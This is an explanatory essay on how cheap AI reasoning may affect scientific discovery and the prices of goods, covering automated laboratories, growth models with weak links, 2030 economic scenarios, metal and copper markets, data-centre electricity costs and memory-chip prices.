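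Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the experiments themselves. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next. Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described an early one in *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020). Their robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture that used light to produce hydrogen from water six times as well as the starting formulas.

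Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, all supposedly new. Josh Leeman and colleagues examined the data and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated analysis had often misread the X-ray measurements, and that many of the products were slightly disordered versions of known compounds. The robots could mix and heat powders around the clock, but identifying the products still required experts.

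The clearest gains so far have come from improving a known process with an easily measured goal. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells. The best mixture cut production costs by 40%. This saving is valuable, but it is a much smaller advance than a new theory or an approved medicine.

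James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. So AI may shift the main cost of research from salaries to equipment, and the rate of discovery would then depend on how many robots and instruments a laboratory can afford.

The most striking figures on AI and new materials can no longer be relied on. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that scientists at a large company had discovered 44% more materials with AI's help. MIT later said it had no confidence in the data or the research, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

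### More papers on fewer topics

Research can speed up while the range of topics it covers narrows. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify natural-science papers that relied on AI methods. In the 2026 *Nature* version, which covers 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

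A likely reason is that AI works best where data is plentiful, which draws researchers towards heavily studied questions. The threefold gap in papers, however, greatly overstates what AI does for a given scientist, because ambitious, well-funded scientists with large teams probably adopt new tools first. Most of the papers also predate today's language models, which can help in fields with little data. Fengli Xu, a co-author of the study, told sciencenews.dk, in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that few hands go up when he asks audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research. When he offers them a junior doctoral student instead, 80% to 90% say yes. A general AI assistant of that kind could spread the use of AI to neglected topics. But a much more recent survey by Codreanu and colleagues also found a tilt towards safer questions.

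In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that the number of papers has grown exponentially for over a century, while progress, as far as anyone can measure it, has stayed level or slowed. If the bottleneck is understanding new ideas and absorbing them into a field, more papers make it worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

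They also worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could improve their forecasts by adding more circles to the planets' paths, and a powerful prediction machine would have made it easier to keep doing this. Errors are another concern. In an earlier review, Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 fields. Data leakage occurs when a model gets information during training that it should see only in the test.

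These are good reasons to doubt that more papers mean more progress, but they don't show that AI is slowing science down. AI can also find errors and explain unfamiliar work, and the slowdown Narayanan and Kapoor describe began long before scientists had AI. Researchers have mixed feelings about AI. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of those in the United States thought the tools would improve the quality of their work.

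The Riemann proof has made the question of understanding a practical one. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, which a file of 17 million lines doesn't do. On this view, mathematics gained very little, since most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. But many published results assume the hypothesis is true, and those now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

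Mathematicians are also likely to get a proof they can read. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and five days after the release somebody posted a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer that it was correct. It is still long, and finding its main ideas may take people much longer than the six weeks Alpöge and Claude needed to produce the original proof.

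## What cheap reasoning does to the price of goods

If AI made thinking almost free, other things would become cheaper to the extent that their prices reflect the cost of thinking. Sam Altman made the broadest version of this argument in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). In a passage that Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes, he argued that AI would make products and services cheaper because labour is "the driving cost" at many stages of production and supply. The price of a loaf of bread covers the wages of the baker, the miller, the farmer, the driver and the people who built the oven, so cheaper labour at each stage would reduce the total cost. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $100 item would cost about $3 after ten years.

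### How much of a price is thinking

Suppose a good costs $100. Of that, $40 pays for thinking work along the whole supply chain, such as design, planning, accounting and management, and the other $60 pays for physical work, energy, materials and rent. If thinking becomes 90% cheaper, the price falls to $4 + $60 = $64, and even free thinking would only lower it to $60.

Robots could also lower the cost of physical work. If that work accounts for $30 of the $60 and robots make it 90% cheaper too, the price falls to $4 + $3 + $30 = $37. The last $30 goes mostly to the owners of land, mineral deposits and machines. Altman's example of a house built by robots leaves these costs out, because it assumes that the buyer already owns the land, the robots mine and refine the materials on site, and the sun supplies the power. The house then costs little more than renting the robots.

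Real goods vary widely in how much of their price pays for thinking. According to the US Department of Agriculture's "food dollar" accounts, which trace wages through the supply chain, roughly half of what Americans spend on domestically produced food pays for labour. Much of that labour is cooking, serving, driving and stacking shelves, which cheap thinking doesn't replace. Thinking makes up even less of the price of petrol. Crude oil usually accounts for about half of the American pump price, and taxes about a sixth, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

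The average price of a new house is about $665,000, according to the National Association of Home Builders' 2024 survey. Construction accounts for 64% of it, the plot for 14%, the builder's profit for 11%, and overheads, sales and marketing for about 9%. Cutting that last item by 90% would lower the price by about 8%, and AI might save something on design and planning as well. Vernon estimates in *Rapid Construction Techniques* that a modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is $60,000 to $200,000, or 9% to 30% of the average price. Vernon suggests that a hundred robots could build most houses in a day, though suppliers would have to deliver materials quite differently, and the plot would cost as much as before.

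Robots are also likely to arrive much later than cheap reasoning. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* estimates that it will take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid prototype with a person's full physical abilities to 100 million or more affordable robots, and no such prototype exists yet.

### Why spending moves to whatever is hard to automate

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay still has to rise with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

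Suppose an economy has 100 hours of labour, and people want equal numbers of gadgets and haircuts. Each takes an hour, so they get 50 of each. A new machine then cuts the labour needed for a gadget to six minutes. The economy can now supply about 91 of each, so a tenfold improvement in half of the economy has raised living standards by 82%. Haircuts now take up 91% of spending. Even if gadgets took no labour and were free, the economy could supply only 100 haircuts.

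Farming has followed this path. Inference Magazine puts agriculture at 0.8% of American output today, though people need food as much as ever. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects the same after human-level AI. In slides published by the Bank of England, he describes an economy where machine-made goods keep getting cheaper and the "human touch" becomes the bottleneck.

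Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, limit economic growth. They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all other tasks stays the same. GDP then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of today's GDP that comes from the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another.

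| σ | Gain from automating software (2% of GDP) | Gain from automating half of all labour, as a stand-in for cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would add only about 1% to GDP, and infinitely productive cognitive work would add just under 20%.

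These figures are low partly because they assume that people whose work is automated do nothing else afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ), and the gain from automating cognitive work would be 78% instead of just under 20%. The fall in the price of the $100 good also assumes that workers can move in this way, since a lower cost means that fewer resources go into each unit and the rest are free for other uses. The value of cheap reasoning therefore depends a lot on whether displaced workers such as accountants can move into remaining jobs such as electrical work.

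Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as machines gradually take over more tasks in both production and research. In their slow case, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American private business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the fast case, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model is no longer realistic at that point, but the contrast shows that incomes depend heavily on whether machines can take over the last few tasks.

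The historical evidence for the slow case is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call heroic. If automation was half as fast as they estimated, the minimum gap for private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Computers are the best precedent for a huge fall in the cost of one input. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Jones as saying that people now have on their desks about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will speed up only once the vast majority of the weak links that limit output are gone. The comparison with computers may understate AI's effect, however. Jones notes in the same paper that a computer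 can invert a matrix at once but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, and AI is starting to make such decisions too.

### What limits the price of work that AI can do

Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that if AI can do a piece of work, nobody will pay a person more for it than the cost of the computation that would replace them. Ord put GPT-5's cost at about $13 an hour on 45-minute programming tasks. If GPT-5 did those tasks as well as an engineer who now costs $120 an hour, the engineer could charge no more than about $13 an hour for them.

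The engineer could still earn more from other work. In Restrepo's model, the limit on a person's pay depends on whichever task they can do that takes the most computation to reproduce. The limit also rises with the opportunity cost of chips, so a programmer could earn more if chips became more valuable for designing drugs.

Restrepo uses the term "bottleneck" work for work that the economy can't keep growing without, such as producing food and energy. AI eventually does all of it, though people may do some of it too. People may also keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, because so many of them are available that hiring them costs less than using chips. Average wages end up higher than before, but output grows with the supply of computation while pay doesn't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

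This supports the long-run version of Altman's claim, but only under the very strong assumptions that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, and that computation grows without limit. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model with enough automation, and examines whether this must happen. If people spent a growing share of their income on things they value because a person made them, labour could keep a substantial share, and those things would stay expensive.

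### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, works out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. It treats about 62% of jobs as cognitive (management, professional, sales and office work) and assumes that AI directly affects only these. It sets σ for the tasks at 0.5.

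| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
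| *Results in 2030* | | | |
| GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The direct gain in productivity is roughly labour's share of income, times the share of work done with AI, times the saving on that work (in logarithms). In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than this because businesses invest in more machines, and the capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would be without AI.

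Baumol's effect appears within four years. In the extreme scenario, an hour of an electrician's time costs a third more, after inflation, than it would have without AI, so goods and services that need a lot of physical work become relatively expensive. Cognitive workers face lower pay and high unemployment.

The supply of capital matters almost as much as AI's abilities. In the main version, the amount of capital rises by 3% for every 1% rise in what it earns. If it rises by only 1% for every 1%, the extreme scenario adds 21% to GDP instead of 32%, and average pay falls 9% below its level without AI instead of rising 10% above it. A long shortage of chips could therefore hold back much of the gain, and the owners of capital would receive most of what remained.

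Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. By their measure, AI now does about 1.4% of the economy's work, so the extreme scenario requires a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. Their figures could be too low because they leave out advances in robots. Faster research adds little by 2030 because physical steps still limit research and new ideas take years to accumulate.

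### The assumption that separates the forecasts

*Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists an even wider range of published estimates of AI's contribution, from 0.07% to 18% a year. The lowest is Daron Acemoglu's, which AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* reports as 0.71% over ten years. The highest is from a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI eventually does every task. Inference Magazine's model falls in between, with AI adding 3% to 9% a year, probably nearer 3%.

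The main disagreement about the next few years is how much work AI will do. Acemoglu assumed that using AI would be worthwhile for just under 5% of tasks within ten years. That is close to the 4% in the modest scenario, and the results are similar.

Over decades, growth depends crucially on whether people remain necessary for some essential tasks. If they do, growth is eventually limited by how fast people can do the remaining work, but that limit disappears if machines can do everything, including building more machines. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' belief in such "weak links". *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, largely because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

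No technology so far has removed every weak link, which supports the economists but doesn't show whether AI combined with robots will. Cheap reasoning alone doesn't meet the condition for explosive growth, because physical work would still need people.

### What has happened so far

The largest savings so far are in software. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with AI agents and put the AI bill at about $120,000. He estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. Five engineers working for 18 months at an assumed $250,000 a year each would cost about $1.9 million. The AI bill plus the lead engineer's pay comes to about a tenth of that, before counting the colleagues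 who helped. In an even faster project, one engineer supervised Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days (Jarred Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

These jobs were unusually suitable because, in a rewrite, the old program already defines what the new one must do, and engineers can test one against the other. With a new product, somebody also has to find out what customers want. Neither rewrite is evidence that anyone paid less for software.

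Most businesses haven't got that far. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau surveys from late 2025 in which 18% of American firms used AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the share has reached a quarter, and over 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that business spending on AI was falling. Businesses could have been using AI less, or paying less for the same use.

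Slow adoption would be normal for a major technology. Inference Magazine points out that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920.

National productivity statistics can't settle the matter yet, because ordinary revisions to the data are as large as the estimated direct gain so far. Using the figures that Korinek and colleagues give for mid-2026, that gain would be 0.6 × 0.014 × (0.30 to 0.45), or between 0.25% and 0.4% in total. In early 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of 2024 productivity growth from 2.3% to 2.7% within a month. Korinek and colleagues expect the scenarios to diverge mostly after 2027.

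Price data are just as hard to interpret, because central banks try to keep overall inflation steady. If some goods become much cheaper to make, their prices may rise more slowly than others instead of falling. In the Bureau's consumer price data, American prices rose by about 75% overall between 2000 and 2022. Television prices fell by more than 95%, after adjusting for better quality, while the price of hospital services more than tripled. Hospital prices rose this much even though hospitals used many computers, which became far cheaper throughout the period.

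### Why a lower cost may not reach the buyer

Suppose a company sells a product for $100 that costs $80 to make, and AI cuts the cost to $60. If rivals can make the same saving, competition will push the price down, to $75 if the mark-up stays at 25%. If the company has no rivals, it can leave the price at $100 and double its profit, though it may choose a lower price to sell more. In the textbook case where sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on half of a cut in the cost of each unit.

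Much thinking work, such as designing a car or developing a drug, costs the same however many units the company sells. Making this work cheaper therefore doesn't change the most profitable price for a company without rivals. It helps buyers mainly by helping new companies enter the market, but a patent or a licensing rule can keep them out. Even RethinkX's *Why will all products and services get cheaper, not just some*, which argues for very broad price falls, accepts that regulation, taxes and market power can keep prices high when costs fall.

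Competition also makes McKinsey's result ambiguous. If every company in an industry saves the same amount and passes it on, customers gain and profits don't change. So AI may have saved money even if the share of companies with higher or lower profits stayed flat. But if large savings had reached customers, prices should have fallen in the industries that use AI most. A fall in the price of AI itself isn't evidence that those prices fell.

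### Why people may spend more on something cheaper

Altman observed in *Three Observations* that lower AI prices lead to much more use. Total spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, which economists call elastic demand. If the price falls tenfold and use grows only threefold, demand is inelastic and spending falls by 70%.

While AI is taking over work that people used to do, each price cut makes more tasks worth giving to it, so spending on it can grow very fast. A company that once paid for one legal review a month might have AI check every contract. But thinking is a poor substitute for physical work, so once AI does most of the thinking, further price cuts may add little to its use. Spending on AI could then shrink as a share of the economy, as spending on food did. Households would have more money left for things that AI can't make cheaply, and where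 the supply is fixed, as with land, their extra spending would push up the price.

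## Raw materials, electricity and land

Cheap reasoning can raise or lower the price of a raw material. It can lower the price by helping geologists find ore, mines and recyclers recover more metal, and engineers replace an expensive material with a common one. The price goes up if AI makes people richer, or if companies build data centres faster than mines and power plants can supply them. Much depends on timing, because demand can jump within months while a new mine takes many years to open.

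A rough formula shows why the delay matters:

rise in price ≈ rise in demand / (supply response + demand response)

The supply and demand responses are the percentage changes in quantity for each 1% change in price. Suppose that within a year, a 1% higher copper price raises supply by 0.1% and cuts the amount buyers want by 0.2%. An unexpected 2% rise in demand then raises the price by about 7%. If a 1% higher price raises supply by 1% once new mines have opened, and buyers respond as before, the same rise in demand raises the price by only about 1.7%.

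### Rent on a fixed supply

The supply of some things, such as land, hardly responds to higher prices, however long buyers wait. Economists call the income from owning such a thing rent. If the people of an island with 100 plots of land earn $10 million a year in total and spend a tenth of it on renting land, each plot brings in $10,000 a year. If their incomes double while the number of plots and the share spent on land stay the same, each plot brings in $20,000. The landowners collect all the extra spending on land without having done anything to earn it.

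### A bet on five metals

The Earth contains only so much of each metal, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected growing populations to make metals ever scarcer. The economist Julian Simon thought that high prices would prompt people to find new supplies and better methods, which would bring prices back down. In 1980 they bet on five metals of Ehrlich's choice: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal, and the loser would pay the change in its value after inflation (Our World in Data, *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades*, 2025). Copper's price fell by about 24% in ten years, so Ehrlich owed $48 for it. The prices of all five metals fell, and he paid $576 in total.

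Ehrlich might have won the bet if it had covered different years. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran it for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, extended the analysis to 2024 for all the metals except tungsten.

| Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1990 | All five metals became cheaper, so Simon won | Our World in Data |
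| Each decade since 1900, metal by metal | Each man wins about half the time | Our World in Data |
| Every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% of the time | Kiel and colleagues |
| 1980 to 2024 | Copper and chromium rose, nickel and tin fell | Kirchner |
| 1900 to 2024 | Chromium and tin rose, copper and nickel fell | Kirchner |

The 61.6% figure somewhat overstates Ehrlich's case. The ten-year periods overlap, so many of them include the boom that came with China's industrialisation, and the data stop in 2008, when prices were still high. Data from Our World in Data support Simon over the long run, because the metals cost roughly what they did in 1900 even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. Better knowledge has kept up with demand over a century, but either can get ahead for ten years. That is a long time in AI, so metals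 could become more expensive throughout the data-centre boom even if Simon was right.

### From a promising site to a working mine

KoBold Metals, an American company, uses AI to decide where to drill. Its software combines maps, physical measurements and old drilling records to estimate where ore is likely to be. *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium* (Whitehead, 2026) describes geologists working in the Congolese bush with tablets connected to such a system. *AI review uncovers historic copper mineralisation targets for Botswana Minerals* (Nkomfe, 2026) reports a similar search through old records, some more than 50 years old, which found signs of copper in cores that earlier companies had drilled when looking for uranium and diamonds. In December 2026 KoBold also agreed to explore a nickel deposit in Burundi, according to *Lifezone and KoBold agree to explore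 Musongati project in Burundi* (Mishra, 2026). All of these are exploration projects rather than new mines.

KoBold's most advanced project is Mingomba, a copper deposit in Zambia. The company bought into it in December 2022 and broke ground in 2026. *KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine* (Hill, 2026) reports that the mine should eventually produce more than 300,000 tons of copper a year, about 1% of what the world uses. Previous owners had already found rich copper there, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed to the discovery. The ore lies about 1,700 metres down, in an area with some of the world's wettest underground mines, and KoBold has never built a mine. Shaft-sinking is due to start in early 2027 and production in the early 2030s, according to SMM's *KoBold Metals Begins Development of Mingomba Copper Project in Zambia* (2026).

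That would still be quick. Copper mines take 17.5 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026). *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers mines of all kinds and found an average of 14 years for 203 mines that had opened and nearly 30 years for 29 that had not. The first figure is too low as a forecast for a new discovery, because it covers only deposits found since 1990 that are already in production and so leaves out the slowest. The second relies partly on estimated opening dates.

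These averages start at discovery, so better searching does not shorten them. A lack of known deposits is not the immediate problem either, since S&P Global lists 263 major copper discoveries since 1990, of which 165 have yet to produce anything. Only 17 of those 165 have reached construction or the stage just before production. AI could still help by finding deposits good enough to be developed ahead of those already waiting. Nobody made a major new copper discovery in 2025, and explorers now drill to about 600 metres on average, nearly 50% deeper than in 2010.

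Depth and falling ore quality are physical limits, but Manalo blames permits for most of the current delays. The Resolution copper mine in Arizona faces both kinds of obstacle. Its ore lies a kilometre beneath land that Native American tribes consider sacred, and the mine may not open until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the ore was discovered. In Ecuador, the government revoked a gold mine's environmental licence after four months because local people feared for their water. A government can change a permit rule much faster than a company can sink a shaft, but some rules protect things that are also physically scarce, such as clean water. AI can speed up environmental studies, but that doesn't reduce local opposition to a mine.

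Getting more out of existing mines avoids much of this. In 2024, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan recovered roughly 97,000 tonnes of copper from old piles of rock that it had once written off. It used data analysis and sensors along with simpler measures, such as covers that keep the piles warm, so AI can explain only part of the recovery.

### Materials on a list and materials in use

A substitute material can relieve a shortage without a new mine. In a 2023 paper, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that generates candidate crystals and predicts whether they would be stable. A crystal counts as stable if it has less energy than any mixture of compounds it could break down into. GNoME produced 2.2 million candidate structures, including about 380,000 predicted to be the most stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures, but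 the paper did not report any in commercial use.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A battery material, for example, must not only be stable but also conduct ions, survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make by the tonne.

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals to match a property the user specifies. Claudio Zeni and colleagues tested it in 2025 by making one of the compounds it proposed, which contains tantalum, chromium and oxygen. They had asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist, then argued that the compound had appeared in the scientific literature in 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the test shows that the model can match a known material to a property, which is useful but falls well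 short of inventing a new material.

In 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported screening 32 million candidate battery materials, narrowing them to 18, and building a small working battery with one that could reduce lithium use by up to 70%. Even a successful material can take a long time to affect the price of lithium. John Goodenough's group published the cathode used in the first lithium-ion batteries in 1980, and Sony started selling the batteries in 1991.

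Work since GNoME has moved towards making and testing materials. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead GNoME, co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025 to connect AI to automated laboratories. The problems with the A-Lab's supposedly new materials suggest that identifying what the robots have made will need as much attention as choosing what to make.

### Copper for data centres

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated in 2025 that data centres would use an average of 400,000 tonnes of copper a year over the following decade, with a peak of 572,000 tonnes in 2028. The world uses about 28 million tonnes a year, so the peak would be about 2% of world use. New power lines to the data centres need copper too.

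Under the earlier assumptions, 2% more demand would raise the copper price by about 7% if it all arrived at once and nobody had expected it. The price rose by around 40% in 2025. That September a mudslide halted the huge Grasberg mine in Indonesia, and its operator's forecasts implied a loss of about 270,000 tonnes of output in 2026. Traders were also moving copper to the United States in case it imposed tariffs. Demand from AI therefore explains at most a small part of the rise, though investors' hopes for AI may also have contributed.

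S&P Global (2025) forecasts that supplies of copper concentrate, the product of most copper mines, will fall 3.8 million tonnes short of demand in 2035. Data centres' average use is about a tenth of that shortfall. Most of the pressure on supply comes from power grids, vehicles and ordinary construction, which would need more copper even without AI.

### Electricity and household bills

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world used 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Data centres therefore accounted for 1.7% of world electricity use and about 8% of the growth in world use that year.

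Much of this electricity wasn't used for AI. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, while consumption at all data centres grew by about 70 TWh. Unless other data centres cut their use, the AI-focused ones used at most about 210 TWh that year, or 0.7% of the world's electricity.

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but an agent or a video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%, which might cancel the saving.

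A new data centre's effect on bills depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on plants and power lines and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh). Each MWh then costs $100, made up of $60 in fixed costs and $40 for fuel. A new data centre then buys another million MWh. If the existing equipment can supply the extra power, the fixed cost falls to about $55 per MWh, and customers pay about $97 per MWh even if the average fuel cost rises to $42. If the utility also has to spend another $150 million a year on equipment, they pay about $110.

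Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that lower prices were the more typical outcome in the United States up to 2024. Data centres may choose states where power is cheap, which could make them appear to lower prices even if they don't. To account for this, the researchers used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. This helps to predict where data centres went and, they argue, doesn't otherwise affect electricity prices once population and economic output are accounted for. A 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. For the average customer, the reduction adds up to about 6% between 2019 and 2024. The highways are a fairly weak predictor, and they may have affected power prices through other industries, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size.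 Watten and colleagues warn that limits on new supply could reverse the effect.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulated American power markets hour by hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centres. In the simulations, data centres raised wholesale prices, which utilities pay to generators, by 2% to 6% nationally and by more than 10% in the region around Virginia, where the increase was about $5 per MWh. A household there that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $4.50 more each month if its supplier passed on the full increase. In Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centres but has built a great deal of new supply, the increase was less than $1 per MWh.

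The two studies can both be right, because Kay and colleagues kept the set of power plants fixed and left out network costs, while Watten and colleagues captured the savings from spreading fixed costs and building newer plants. Kay and colleagues project that wholesale prices in 2028 will be about 20% higher than without data centres if construction is moderate, and 50% higher if every planned site opens and runs at full power, which they consider highly improbable.

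The strain is already clear in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available. Its independent monitor estimates that data centres raised these payments by $10.48 per MWh in the first seven months of 2026, which is 9% of total wholesale costs (Utility Dive, 2026). Total costs rose by $36.96 per MWh from a year earlier, so the added payments account for at most 28% of the increase. The estimate excludes any effect data centres had on the price of the energy itself.

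Some of the money pays for demand that may never appear. Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of PJM's December 2025 auction, and $6.2 billion of that $6.5 billion was for data centres that didn't exist yet, according to Utility Dive. After a later auction, the head of the monitoring firm told Industrial Info Resources that all PJM customers bear such costs and that the data centres aren't paying them themselves.

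New electricity supply is slow to arrive for both physical and administrative reasons. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the factories can't keep up. Even a finished plant needs a grid connection, which can take years to get, and higher prices alone won't bring much new power if plants can't connect. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, note that PJM expects peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, while constraints outside the market hold back new plants.

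AI has so far had a modest effect on electricity bills in the United States as a whole. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States* finds that average prices largely tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and outpaced it in 2025 for reasons that varied by region. In California, for example, wildfire costs affect prices far more than data centres do.

### Memory chips and ordinary electronics

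AI has had a much larger effect on the price of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from the same kind of silicon wafers as the memory in phones and laptops. The memory maker Micron says high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer to store the same amount of data. If a factory switches 20 of its 100 wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, its output of ordinary memory falls by a fifth, and the high-bandwidth memory it gains holds only as much data as about seven wafers of ordinary memory.

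The research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for conventional working memory would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. Micron had announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so it could supply faster-growing customers. In February 2026, Gartner forecast that memory and storage prices would rise by 130% by the end of the year, making PCs 17% more expensive than in 2025 and smartphones 13%. The PC forecast would follow if memory and storage made up about 13% of a PC's price and sellers passed on the full increase.

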